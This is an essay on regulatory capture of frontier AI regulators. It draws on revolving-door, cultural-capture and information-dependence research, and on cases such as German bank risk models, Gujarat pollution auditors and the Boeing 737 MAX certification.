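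Early studies found little evidence of disproportionate business influence, according to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). The paper also describes Love's work on 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, which Love explains as a way to build a record that would survive a lawsuit.

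Love's result is compatible with Yackee and Yackee's, because an agency can reject most of what businesses ask for and still accept more from them than from anyone else. Neither result shows capture, since the agency may have accepted a request because the business pointed out a real mistake.

There are few agency rules on AI to study. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 comments from 40 federal AI dockets, the public files where agencies gather comments. They included only dockets that led to a government response, such as guidance, a white paper or a report. They studied the evidence commenters supplied but not what the agencies did with it. The visible fights over frontier AI safety have taken place in legislatures and governors' offices, where no procedure requires anyone to publish each request and answer it.

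### Objections to the charge

Defenders of the companies can point out that a company may oppose a bill without opposing safety. A badly drafted duty can take engineers away from useful work, and companies are often the first to notice. Many supporters of regulation could accept at least one of the changes to SB 1047, the removal of criminal liability that might have frightened honest employees. Each objection should be judged on its content, and "innovation will suffer" is a weak one unless the company can say which useful activity the rule would stop.

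Anthropic and OpenAI took different sides on the final version of SB 1047 and on SB 53, and people linked to the two companies financed rival political networks. An official who hears from both companies is harder to mislead than one who hears a single industry position. Their rivalry protects the public less where their interests coincide. Every large developer saves money if penalties are low and nobody audits its work, so attempts to weaken penalties and audit requirements would probably meet the least opposition from within the industry.

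In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its opposition to four California bills. This is evidence that the company won't resist every state rule, but the timing weakens that evidence. In even-numbered years California's legislature must pass bills by the end of August, so a company that withdraws its objections in September can help persuade the governor to sign a bill but can no longer help restore provisions that legislators have removed.

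## Careers, status and shared networks between developers and regulators

Careers and friendships can affect how an official treats a company, though they leave fewer public records than lobbying and campaign spending. Someone who tests AI models for a government might soften a report because she hopes the developer will hire her, or because she used to work there, likes the people and trusts their judgement.

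The first motive is a material interest in a future job, the usual worry about the revolving door. The second is cultural capture, which can occur without a job offer. *Cultural Capture of Competition Policy* (2022) makes the same distinction between officials' self-interest and the disproportionate social influence of business representatives. The two motives should lead to different behaviour. If the tester wants a job, she should become stricter when the company stops hiring, and be lenient towards other companies that might employ her. A hiring freeze should make no difference if she identifies with the company.

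### Identity, status and relationships

The theory of cultural capture comes mainly from the law professor James Kwak. His *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) tried to explain why US bank regulators so often took the banks' side in the two decades before the 2007–2009 crisis. In one case, a Californian sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the main regulator of national banks proposed a rule classing late fees as interest, which meant that the fees were subject only to the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won.

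Kwak did not think bribes or job offers could fully explain such decisions, because many officials sincerely believed that freer markets would make credit cheaper. He asked why they accepted that belief so easily and proposed three channels of influence.

The first is identity, meaning that regulators are more likely to adopt the positions of people they see as members of their own group. Experiments suggest that even arbitrary groups have this effect. Swiss officer trainees who were randomly assigned to platoons trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons. In finance, 148 former employees of regulatory agencies registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010, so regulators were often meeting people much like themselves. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff who were setting up a new consumer protection agency. A bank executive mistook an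 employee of the bank's existing regulator for one of the visitors and introduced himself. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

How an official sees her job also affects which arguments she finds persuasive. One who sees herself as a steward of efficient markets will be more open to the argument for late fees than one who sees herself as a defender of ordinary borrowers, even if both want borrowers to be better off.

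Status is the second channel. People defer to those of higher social, economic or intellectual standing, even when that standing is irrelevant to the question. In one experiment, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz results but in fact almost at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Wall Street had wealth, glamour and Nobel laureates, and at its peak it hired 40 percent of the Princeton seniors who went straight into work. Regulators who could not follow the mathematics of a new risk model had to choose between an old rule that everyone knew was crude and a theory that famous economists supported.

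The third channel is relationships. Officials find it harder to act against people in their social networks because they want to keep those people's good opinion. Kwak quotes a blogger who felt more sympathy for US Treasury officials after a friendly meeting with them and concluded that he had been "corrupted, a little", although the only material benefit on offer was cookies. Industry has an advantage because it has the money to keep meeting officials. After Congress reformed financial regulation in 2010, the chair of the agency that oversees derivatives said that of 475 meetings in five months, more than 90 percent were probably with large institutions or corporations.

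Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most where regulators resemble the industry's representatives, have many social ties to them, admire the industry's purpose or standing, and face technical questions without clear answers. Frontier AI meets most of these conditions. Government testers and company researchers often have the same training. Developers pay far more than governments and say they are working to cure diseases and prevent catastrophes. The science of measuring a model's dangers is unsettled, so officials may have to rely on the judgment of people they trust.

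Kwak writes that few people went to Washington before the financial crisis to protect the public from banks, but some people join AI safety institutes because they fear what the technology could do. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff probably arrive with strong views about protecting the environment. An AI safety institute could come to resemble either, depending on whom it hires.

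### Influence that nobody intended

In his chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, Kwak accepts that cultural capture will sometimes fall outside their definition of capture, which requires intent. A bank that cultivates regulators to win their loyalty meets that requirement, but one that regulators merely admire does not.

Heims and Moxon (2023) argue in *Mechanisms of regulatory capture* that capture doesn't require intent, since officials who share an identity and social circle with an industry may sacrifice the public interest to it without anyone having planned this. *Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a London School of Economics systematic review of 39 works, also leaves intent out of its definition. It defines cultural capture as social and psychological processes that align regulators' beliefs and behaviour with those of the companies they regulate, and that push other viewpoints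 aside.

Defining capture to require intent keeps critics from applying the term to every agreement between an official and a company, but it leaves out unplanned influence, which harms the public just as much. Wei and colleagues' two-part definition is better because it does not require intent. It does require proof of harm and of industry influence, and a shared background is not proof of either.

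### Evidence on future jobs

The best evidence that future jobs affect officials' decisions comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many leave after a few years for law firms that file applications for inventors. After two years an examiner earned about $75,000 to $104,000 at 2024 rates, while a new patent attorney could earn up to $160,000. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners.

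Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. They could not have produced this gap by choosing easy applications, because the patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist group. Tabakovic and Wollmann also found the gap when they compared the same examiner's decisions on different firms, so it does not simply reflect examiners who were lenient with everyone.

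Other results suggest that examiners were more likely to be seeking jobs than to have joined firms they came to respect for filing good applications. Examiners were also 6.2 to 11 percent more generous to firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, as one would expect if they wanted to please several possible employers in a place where they hoped to live. They favoured firms near their old universities too. The effect was larger in years when firms were hiring. The patents they granted to future employers later received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations, a common measure of quality, which suggests that the examiners had lowered their standards.

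Nearly all the employers in this study were law firms rather than the companies that would own the patents, so the closest parallel in AI may be an official who hopes to join an auditor or a consultancy, not a developer. Tabakovic and Wollmann also point out that social norms could produce the same pattern as a tacit exchange of favours, so even this unusually detailed study does not fully separate financial motives from cultural influence.

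Tabakovic and Wollmann cite studies of other agencies that found a different pattern. Some found no evidence of capture among bank examiners, and one found that law firms defending companies against the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) hired its harsher lawyers. A firm may value someone who knows how to build a strong case against its clients, and an AI developer might likewise prefer to recruit the tester who found the most flaws in its models. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) also reports that the revolving door looks harmful in research on some agencies but not others.

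### Evidence on cultural capture

Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, tested the identity channel with a survey of 254 supervisors at the Dutch central bank and the country's financial markets authority. The supervisors rated their agreement with statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult". They also reported how long they had worked in finance and how they thought their boss would rate their work. Those who had worked longer in finance identified with the sector more strongly, and those who identified with it more strongly expected lower ratings.

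The effect of past jobs through this route was tiny. An extra 6.4 years in finance (one standard deviation) was associated with a performance rating about 0.03 standard deviations lower, or roughly 0.02 points on a seven-point scale. Supervisors' identification with finance was almost unrelated to their performance in the raw data, with a correlation of −0.05. The negative link appeared only after Veltrop and de Haan controlled for other factors, including how strongly supervisors identified with their own profession.

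The survey also covered whether supervisors carried out their duties adequately, which is different from whether they were lenient. A captured supervisor might honestly believe that her boss was pleased with her work. The study therefore provides good evidence that people carry an industry identity into government, but weak evidence that this makes them worse regulators.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure cultural capture. The London School of Economics review found seven descriptions of it and ten proposed mechanisms, which it grouped under closeness, homogeneity, avoidance, identities and networks. It also proposed 33 behavioural signs that researchers could look for. This list should make future accusations easier to test, but it is not evidence that capture is common.

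Heims and Moxon show what a careful test looks like. They studied how the British medicines regulator handled Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker, Merck, withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Many politicians and journalists blamed capture. To establish cultural capture, Heims and Moxon looked for a sequence of events:

1. Officials and the company share a way of thinking.
2. Officials fail to question what the company tells them.
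3. They ignore or dismiss outside critics.
4. Their decision rests overwhelmingly on the company's view, at the public's expense.

They set out similar steps for the revolving door and for information overload, and compared all three with official files, court papers and press reports. They found elements of each mechanism, but only limited capture. One member of the regulator's advisory committee was a consultant to Merck and led a trial of the drug. He left the room when the committee discussed the licence. When new safety concerns arose, the chair asked him to stay for the discussion because of his expertise, but he took no part in deciding on a new warning label. *The limits of regulatory capture*, a study of how a British financial regulator failed to stop the mis-selling of payment protection insurance, also found that capture alone could not explain the failure. The regulator's organisational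 blind spots and concern for its reputation also contributed.

Kwak wrote in 2014 that in most cases it will be impossible to prove that cultural capture determined a decision, because there are always several explanations for why someone holds a belief. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he repeated this point but gave an unusually direct example from the SEC's investigation of Goldman Sachs. In an email, the head of the responsible team expressed sympathy for people accused of breaking securities law, describing them as "good people who have done one bad thing". James Kidney, an SEC lawyer who wanted to pursue senior executives, warned his colleagues against adopting the thinking of the people behind the deals. Even in this case, Kwak could not tell whether the SEC would have won the broader case that Kidney wanted to bring.

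### Moves between AI developers and governments

Several people who built government AI testing came from the companies whose models they test. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of UK AISI, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI the following year. He had led research at OpenAI on making language models behave as intended.

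People have moved from government to developers too. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the UK AI Safety Institute, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. The British committee that reviewed former ministers' jobs barred him from lobbying the government for either company until two years after he left office. Sunak said he would give his pay to charity.

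Senior White House posts went to people from investment and technology companies. Sacks, the former AI adviser, had co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser on AI, came from Andreessen Horowitz. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, had been an executive at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations. He had joined Scale AI after serving in Trump's first administration, so he had moved from government to industry and back.

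None of these moves shows that anyone made a biased decision. Kelly's institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day in August 2024, so its best-known decision gave her later employer no visible advantage. Nobody could repeat Tabakovic and Wollmann's test on her or Sunak, because it requires thousands of comparable decisions about many firms. An AI safety institute deals with only a few developers and publishes only some of its findings.

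The direction of a move affects which capture mechanism is plausible. Irving, Leung and Christiano came from developers, so a critic could reasonably ask whether they brought an industry identity with them, as the supervisors in Veltrop and de Haan's study did. Kelly and Sunak went to developers, so the question is whether the prospect of a job affected their earlier decisions. Showing that it did would require evidence that they were considering such jobs at the time and that a decision changed in the company's favour.

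European Union officials must tell their institution about any job they plan to take within two years of leaving, and the institution can forbid it or attach conditions. The rule covers people leaving the AI Office but does little about the friendships and loyalties of those who arrive from industry.

### Two rival networks

Each side in the dispute over AI safety rules accuses the other of belonging to a network that has gained control of policy. The network that favours stricter rules links charitable funders, evaluators and Anthropic. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. When it announced the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, and was engaged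 to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky joined the company in 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, who provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, was an early investor in Anthropic.

Open Philanthropy itself publicly disclosed the personal ties. Moskovitz has said he moved his Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle so that any gains would go to charity. Amodei has answered the charge of capture by pointing to SB 53's exemptions for smaller companies.

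The rival network links venture capital, technology companies and White House advisers who favour lighter rules. David Sacks kept his position at Craft Ventures while advising the president part-time. In 2025, the White House gave him ethics waivers to work on AI and cryptocurrency policy although he still held some investments in those fields. Andreessen Horowitz, Sriram Krishnan's former firm, helped fund the political network Leading the Future.

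Sacks denied having a conflict of interest. According to the waivers, he had sold or was selling many of his relevant holdings, and the rest were too small a part of his wealth to be likely to affect his work. Andreessen Horowitz says it opposes state AI laws because a patchwork of them would hurt startups most.

All of Kwak's channels could operate in both networks, because the members of each share beliefs, admire the same people and meet often. A venture capital firm profits directly if regulation costs its companies less, whereas a charity gains nothing financially from a safety rule unless it or its donors own part of a developer.

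Regulatory capture refers to influence by the regulated industry. A foundation that persuades officials to fear AI is not a regulated company, just as an environmental group is not a polluter, so its influence could be excessive or mistaken without being capture. The accusation becomes relevant if the foundation's influence serves a developer's interests at the public's expense, and the investment in Anthropic gives critics a reason to ask whether it does. A venture capital firm that owns shares in AI companies is more clearly part of the industry.

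The first of Heims and Moxon's steps is easy to document for both networks, because members of each have published their views at length, but the later steps are much harder. A critic of the safety network would have to show that testing institutes dismissed sound objections from outsiders and harmed the public by adopting Anthropic's position. A critic of the investors' network would have to show the same about White House staff, for instance when they prepared the December 2025 order against state AI laws. Material interest, a shared outlook and an honest belief in light regulation would each be expected to lead to that order, so it is not evidence of which one mattered.

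### METR's independence

METR is a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, and governments and journalists often rely on its results. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and METR began as a team within the research organisation that Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. This history places METR in the safety network, but doesn't by itself show whose interests METR serves.

METR says that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, which removes the most obvious material incentive to favor them. But it has accepted free model access and compute credits. It also depends on developers for access to unreleased models, and a developer could withdraw that access after an unwelcome report. When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

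The disclosure helps readers judge the report, but an evaluator that needs approval to publish from the company it evaluates is not fully independent. This is a more serious concern than Barnes's former job, because an evaluator with no ties to OpenAI would face the same pressure under the same terms. A legal right of access and publication would protect METR despite its founder's past. Developers have since offered some outside evaluators a place inside their companies, which could give the evaluators better information but would also bring them closer to the people they assess.

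### Whether governments could hire anyone else

Defenders of these appointments can argue that almost nobody outside the networks has the necessary skills. Only a few companies train frontier models, so most people who know how such models behave during training have worked for one of them. A government that refused to hire these people would have to accept developers' claims that its own staff could not check. Financial regulators face the same problem. Veltrop and de Haan report that about half of Dutch supervisors came from the financial industry, and explain that authorities need people who understand the industry's new products.

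This is a good reason to hire former developers as testers, but a weaker reason to hire them for other posts. Deciding how much risk the public should accept requires judgement about law, security and public health, and many people with that judgement have never worked for an AI company. A venture capitalist doesn't necessarily know more than a university researcher about how to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

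The shortage of technical experts also makes cultural capture more likely. Kwak expects officials to rely on identity, status and relationships when a question is too technical for them to settle from the evidence. If only a few people can judge a claim about an AI model, and most of them once worked together, few outsiders will be able to catch a mistake they share.

The Vioxx committee used the Merck consultant's knowledge but excluded him from the decisions. An AI safety institute could make a similar compromise by letting a former OpenAI employee design a test and explain the results, while a colleague without that connection judges whether an OpenAI model has passed. This would be difficult for a very small team, but the institute would lose more by refusing to hire the person.

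### Remedies for each mechanism

Cooling-off periods delay an official's move to a regulated company or temporarily bar her from lobbying former colleagues. They weaken the financial incentive to be lenient but do not remove it. Suppose a developer would pay an official $300,000 a year more than the government does, and she expects to work there for five years. If leniency raises her chance of getting the job by ten percentage points, it is worth $150,000 to her (0.1 × 5 × $300,000). If a two-year ban cuts her time at the developer to three years, leniency is still worth $90,000.

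The ban is also expensive for honest officials. Someone who planned to return to industry would lose $600,000 by waiting two years, and might never join the government. For this reason, Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that their results do not by themselves justify cooling-off periods. They add that the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder. A short ban on lobbying one's former agency is easier to defend than a ban on technical work, because it costs the official less and stops her from using personal connections to influence the agency.

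Cooling-off periods look less promising for regulators who come from industry. Veltrop and de Haan found that supervisors who had left finance still identified with it, and concluded that cooling-off periods would do little about this. That conclusion is reasonable but untested, because their survey did not compare people who had waited with people who had not.

Rotation reassigns supervisors to different companies before they grow too close to any one of them. Veltrop and de Haan doubt that it works because, they say, identification with the sector does not depend on how long someone has been a supervisor. But in their own regression, supervisors with longer service identified slightly more with finance (a standardised coefficient of 0.14, significant at the 5 percent level). This gives rotation some support, although the reason may be that people who like the sector stay longer. With only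 a few frontier developers to oversee, an institute that rotated its staff would lose much of its hard-won knowledge of each company's systems.

The survey offers more encouragement for a strong professional identity. In its final model, the effect of identifying with finance on self-rated performance was

effect = −0.20 + 0.17 × P,

where P is the strength of a supervisor's professional identity, in standard deviations from the average. For a supervisor one standard deviation below average, the effect was −0.37. For one equally far above average, it was −0.03, or almost nothing. Veltrop and de Haan suggest training courses and professional associations to build such an identity. The evidence is a single survey with self-reported performance, and supervisors with a strong professional identity may differ in other ways. AI evaluation is also so new that it has no established profession to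 identify with. Common standards and a duty to publish would help to create one.

An institute could also appoint devil's advocates to argue against the prevailing view. Kwak cites an experiment in which people playing opponents in a lawsuit had to list the weaknesses of their own case. This removed their self-serving bias and made them more likely to settle. Dissent has had less effect in real institutions. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan warned at the US Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. Senior figures criticised him, and the Federal Reserve did not change its policy. Kidney also lost his argument at the SEC. A devil's advocate in an AI safety institute would therefore need more than permission to disagree. For example, a rule could require the institute to answer each objection in writing before it approves a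 test or a threshold.

Kwak also discusses tripartism, in which a non-governmental organisation gets full access to the regulatory process and the right to enforce the rules. Its designers relied on competition between such organisations to keep any one of them from being captured. An AI safety institute that gave this role to METR alone would add another member of a network it already hires from. The institute would get a better check by also admitting evaluators who share neither METR's funders nor its history, including some who think the safety network exaggerates the danger.

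## How dependence on industry information captures regulators

Even officials with no friends in an industry and no wish to work there usually have to rely on what its companies tell them. A drug company knows more about its new medicine than any government does, and a bank knows more about its borrowers. This dependence can lead to capture, but it doesn't have to, and outsiders can rarely tell from the paperwork whether it has, because a sceptical regulator and a captured one may read the same documents.

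### Dependence, deception and cognitive capture

A regulator depends on a firm when she needs information that only the firm has. The firm misleads her when it gives her false or one-sided information and she believes it. In cognitive capture, she adopts the firm's view of the problem, including which dangers matter and how much proof is enough. This can happen even if the firm never tells her anything false.

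Suppose that 30 percent of the products of a certain type are dangerous. The firm that makes them tests each one and reports the result. It always reports a safe product as safe, but it also reports half of the dangerous ones as safe. Out of 100 products, 85 will then carry a "safe" report, and 15 of those will be dangerous:

P(dangerous | "safe") = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.15 / 0.85 ≈ 17.6%.

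The report is useful because it lowers the risk from 30 percent to 17.6 percent. If independent checks catch half of the false reports, 7.5 of the remaining 77.5 products are dangerous, and the risk falls to 9.7 percent.

A regulator who makes this discount depends on the firm but is not cognitively captured. A regulator who believes the firm's claim that it misses only one dangerous product in ten would put the risk at 4.1 percent before any checks, and the firm would have misled her. A regulator who reads the report as proof puts the risk at zero. She has adopted the firm's confidence in its own tests and will see no reason to pay for independent checks.

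The calculation covers only the danger that the firm tested for. A regulator could do it correctly and still be cognitively captured if she let the firm decide which dangers to include.

Kwak takes the phrase "cognitive regulatory capture" from the economist Willem Buiter, who applied it to the US Federal Reserve in 2008. Buiter thought its officials had absorbed Wall Street's fears and objectives "as if by osmosis". This can happen through the social channels Kwak describes or through reliance on an industry's information. In March 2008, for example, the Federal Reserve began lending to securities dealers against hard-to-price assets and accepted valuations from the dealers' clearing banks.

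Buiter also complained that the Federal Reserve had cut interest rates too far, by 3.25 percentage points in a year, because it mistook trouble in financial markets for trouble in the wider economy. That complaint now looks weak, because within weeks the financial system came close to collapse, and by December the Federal Reserve had cut rates almost to zero. The valuations are better evidence of capture, since the Federal Reserve could have asked someone without a stake to price the assets. Officials who agree with an industry may be right, so a critic has to show that they accepted a claim they should have checked.

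### Paying a regulator to keep quiet

A firm may also try to buy a regulator's silence about something she has found out herself. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) presents an influential model of this involving a firm, an agency and Congress.

The firm is a monopoly, and Congress pays its costs. It produces q units at a cost of C = (β − e)q, where β measures how expensive its technology is and e measures how hard its managers work to cut costs. Congress sees the total cost but neither β nor e. A firm with cheap technology can therefore pretend to have expensive technology, work less and collect the same payment. Its extra profit from the pretence is

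Φ(e) = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ).

Here e is the effort that Congress expects from a firm with expensive technology, ψ(e) is the burden of that effort on the managers, and Δβ is the difference between the two technologies.

The agency investigates and sometimes discovers which technology the firm has. It can then report its proof or claim to have found nothing, but it cannot forge evidence. If the agency has proof that the technology is low-cost, an honest report would cost the firm Φ(e), so the firm would pay up to that amount to prevent one. Favours such as a future job are an inefficient way to pay, because the firm must spend 1 + λ to give the agency a benefit worth 1. Congress can therefore outbid the firm by offering the agency a reward of Φ(e)/(1 + λ) for the proof.

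Suppose ψ(e) = e²/2, Δβ = 2 and e = 6. The firm's stake in the regulator's silence is then ψ(6) − ψ(4) = 18 − 8 = 10. If half of what the firm spends on favours is wasted (λ = 1), the regulator can receive at most 5, so Congress has to offer it a reward of 5 to match. Congress can also reduce the stake by expecting less effort. With an expected effort of 4, the stake falls to 8 − 2 = 6 and the reward to 3, but firms whose technology really is expensive then do less to cut their costs.

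Congress's best policy combines a reward with weaker incentives. Nobody then pays a bribe, because buying silence would cost more than it is worth. The threat of capture still makes regulation worse, but an investigator who looked only for bribes would find nothing wrong.

The model also departs from Stigler's idea that regulation goes to the group willing to pay most. Because the agency can only hide evidence, a group has power only if it gains from Congress's ignorance. Consumers who want more output at lower prices gain nothing from it, so they have no power in the model, however well they organise. An environmental group that wants less output does gain, and its pressure adds to the firm's instead of cancelling it. The firm's profit can even rise as the group grows stronger. Laffont and Tirole note that this alliance depends on assuming Congress can't shut the firm down.

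They admit that they oversimplify by assuming Congress wants only the public good. For technical regulation, a bigger limitation is their assumption that the agency can find hard proof by itself. The model fits an inspector who finds a falsified logbook better than it fits an official who must interpret a test she could not have designed.

### When only the industry understands the problem

In *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), the political scientist Nolan McCarty models a legislature that decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. Only the firm understands what different policies would do, and the agency can learn about them only by monitoring how the firm regulates itself. McCarty's main result is that as policy becomes more complex, outcomes move towards what the firm prefers.

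Suppose, as a simplification, that an agency wants a strictness of 10 on some scale and a firm wants 4. If the agency writes its own rule, it will miss its target by m because it misjudges what the rule will do. It therefore does at least as well by accepting any standard from the firm that is within m of 10. When m is 3, the firm has to offer 7. When m is 5, it can offer 5, and once m reaches 6, it gets the 4 it wants without bribing the agency or lying to it.

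Moss and Carpenter conclude from McCarty's work that relying on the industry may sometimes be better for the public than banning an activity or leaving it unregulated. This conclusion is right but incomplete, because legislators and firms both affect how large m is. Baxter, in *Understanding Regulatory Capture*, notes that regulators with fewer resources must rely more on the industry they supervise. If companies lobbied for the small budget, the resulting rules can meet the two-part definition of capture even though the officials did their best. Complexity can have the same effect. Weber (2012), in *Structural Reform as Antidote to Complexity Capture*, warns of this risk in finance, where regulators rely heavily on banks for information.

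McCarty also finds that when the agency's goals differ greatly from the firm's, the firm invests less in regulating itself, and so learns less about its own products, because it fears that the agency will use the results against it. For example, a company that expects every safety study to lead to a new restriction may stop commissioning them.

Tai (2019), in *Harnessing Industry Influence*, argues against shutting companies out of rulemaking. Companies pay to produce information partly because they hope to influence the rules, so if they lose that influence, the regulator loses some of the information. The argument is weaker where the law can require a study, and strongest where officials don't know enough to say which study they need.

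### Burying the agency in material

A regulator can also have too much information. US agencies must consider every comment on a draft rule, however long or unclear. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) blames Congress and the courts for failing to require any filtering. An agency that overlooks an important objection may lose in court, so a company gains by raising every objection it can think of, with technical reports attached. Officials then spend their time on that company's concerns, while groups with few experts drop out. Wagner finds it ironic that lawyers developed some of the doctrines responsible to make agency decisions more open.

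A firm that floods an agency with material can raise risk without lying more often. In the example of the dangerous products, independent checks caught half of the false reports. Suppose this was because officials had time to check half of the material. If the firm sends two and a half times as much, they can check only a fifth. The chance that a product is dangerous despite an unchallenged "safe" report then rises from 9.7 to 14.6 percent (0.12/0.82).

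Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters later looked for evidence in 90 US rules on toxic air pollution (*Rulemaking in the Shade*, 2011). Before the Environmental Protection Agency published its drafts, it had about 170 times as many recorded informal contacts with industry as with public-interest groups. Public-interest groups commented on fewer than half of the drafts. These figures show how one-sided the information was, but not how much the volume of industry information changed the rules. Some of the contacts must also have been useful, since the agency needed to know how the factories worked.

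### Banks that measured their own risk

German banks provide some of the clearest evidence that firms slant the information they give regulators. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that the banks can absorb losses. Before 2007, the requirement for a loan to a company did not depend on how risky the company was. The international rules known as Basel II then let a bank with an approved model estimate each borrower's chance of default, and a lower estimate reduced the capital the bank needed.

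Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the old rule. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, compares the two groups. Actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the models predicted. Loans made under the models required less capital than loans under the old rule but defaulted more often.

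Banks also charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk and left it out of what they told the regulator, rather than making an honest mistake. Underreporting was worse at banks that had more to gain from it. The study doesn't show what the supervisors believed, and they may have suspected the estimates were wrong but been unable to disprove them. It is therefore weak evidence of cognitive capture, though it is good evidence that firms misled regulators.

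Small banks that could not afford such models lost business to large ones that could, so the complicated rules became a barrier to entry as well as a source of bad information.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission made a similar bargain in 2004, when it let the largest investment banks calculate their capital with internal models in exchange for new oversight powers. Kwak reports that the commission hardly used those powers.

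The Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, later limited what a bank could gain from an optimistic model. Under a 2017 agreement, a bank's total risk, as measured by its models, can't fall below 72.5 percent of the figure from the standard method. The same kind of remedy follows from Laffont and Tirole's model. The limit makes misleading the regulator less profitable, though it leaves the regulator no better informed.

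### Who chooses the pollution auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories must hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative by randomly moving about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years.

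Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Independent technicians measured a random sample of the emissions again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. Technicians who remeasured particle emissions found that 29 percent of the audits had wrongly reported a plant as within the limit. The new system made false reports of compliance about 80 percent less likely. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

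This evidence is unusually strong because plants were randomly assigned to the new system. But the experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. The old auditors were also hiding something that anyone with the right equipment could measure. Assigning auditors at random would help much less if they all shared a mistaken idea of what to measure.

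Inspecting more often is not enough by itself. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports on an experiment in which Gujarat's regulator more than doubled a plant's chance of being inspected. Inspectors cited more violations, but they were no more likely to catch the most extreme polluters, and average emissions did not fall significantly. Officials had already been using their local knowledge to visit the worst plants, so the additional random visits mostly went to plants that polluted less.

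### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft manufacturers in the United States certify much of their own work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of their employees, whom the manufacturers still pay, to act on its behalf. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that it would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all of this work itself. This kind of delegation also has a good safety record. Between February 2009 and April 2018, no passenger on a US airline died in a crash.

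Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, a single faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

During those years Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees in the original design to 2.5 degrees in the final one. A panel of US and foreign aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate.

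The House of Representatives' transport committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had not shared a damaging simulator test with the FAA. In the 2012 test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and he described the result as catastrophic. The FAA's guidance assumed a response within four seconds. The committee also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of respondents who worked on the FAA's behalf said they had felt undue pressure. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

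Dependence and deception explain much of this, but they don't explain what happened between the crashes. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the flaw could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The FAA had already ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Officials had their own estimate of the danger, yet they still accepted Boeing's assumption that trained pilots would cope. That looks more like cognitive capture, although officials may also have been reluctant to ground a popular aircraft after one accident, whether or not they shared Boeing's view.

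### Why drug approval is different

Drug regulators depend on industry at least as heavily. A company pays for and runs the trials of its own medicine and picks the doctors who take part. Even so, Moss and Carpenter single out American drug regulation as an exception to the problem McCarty described, because the information it produces outweighs the disadvantages of complexity.

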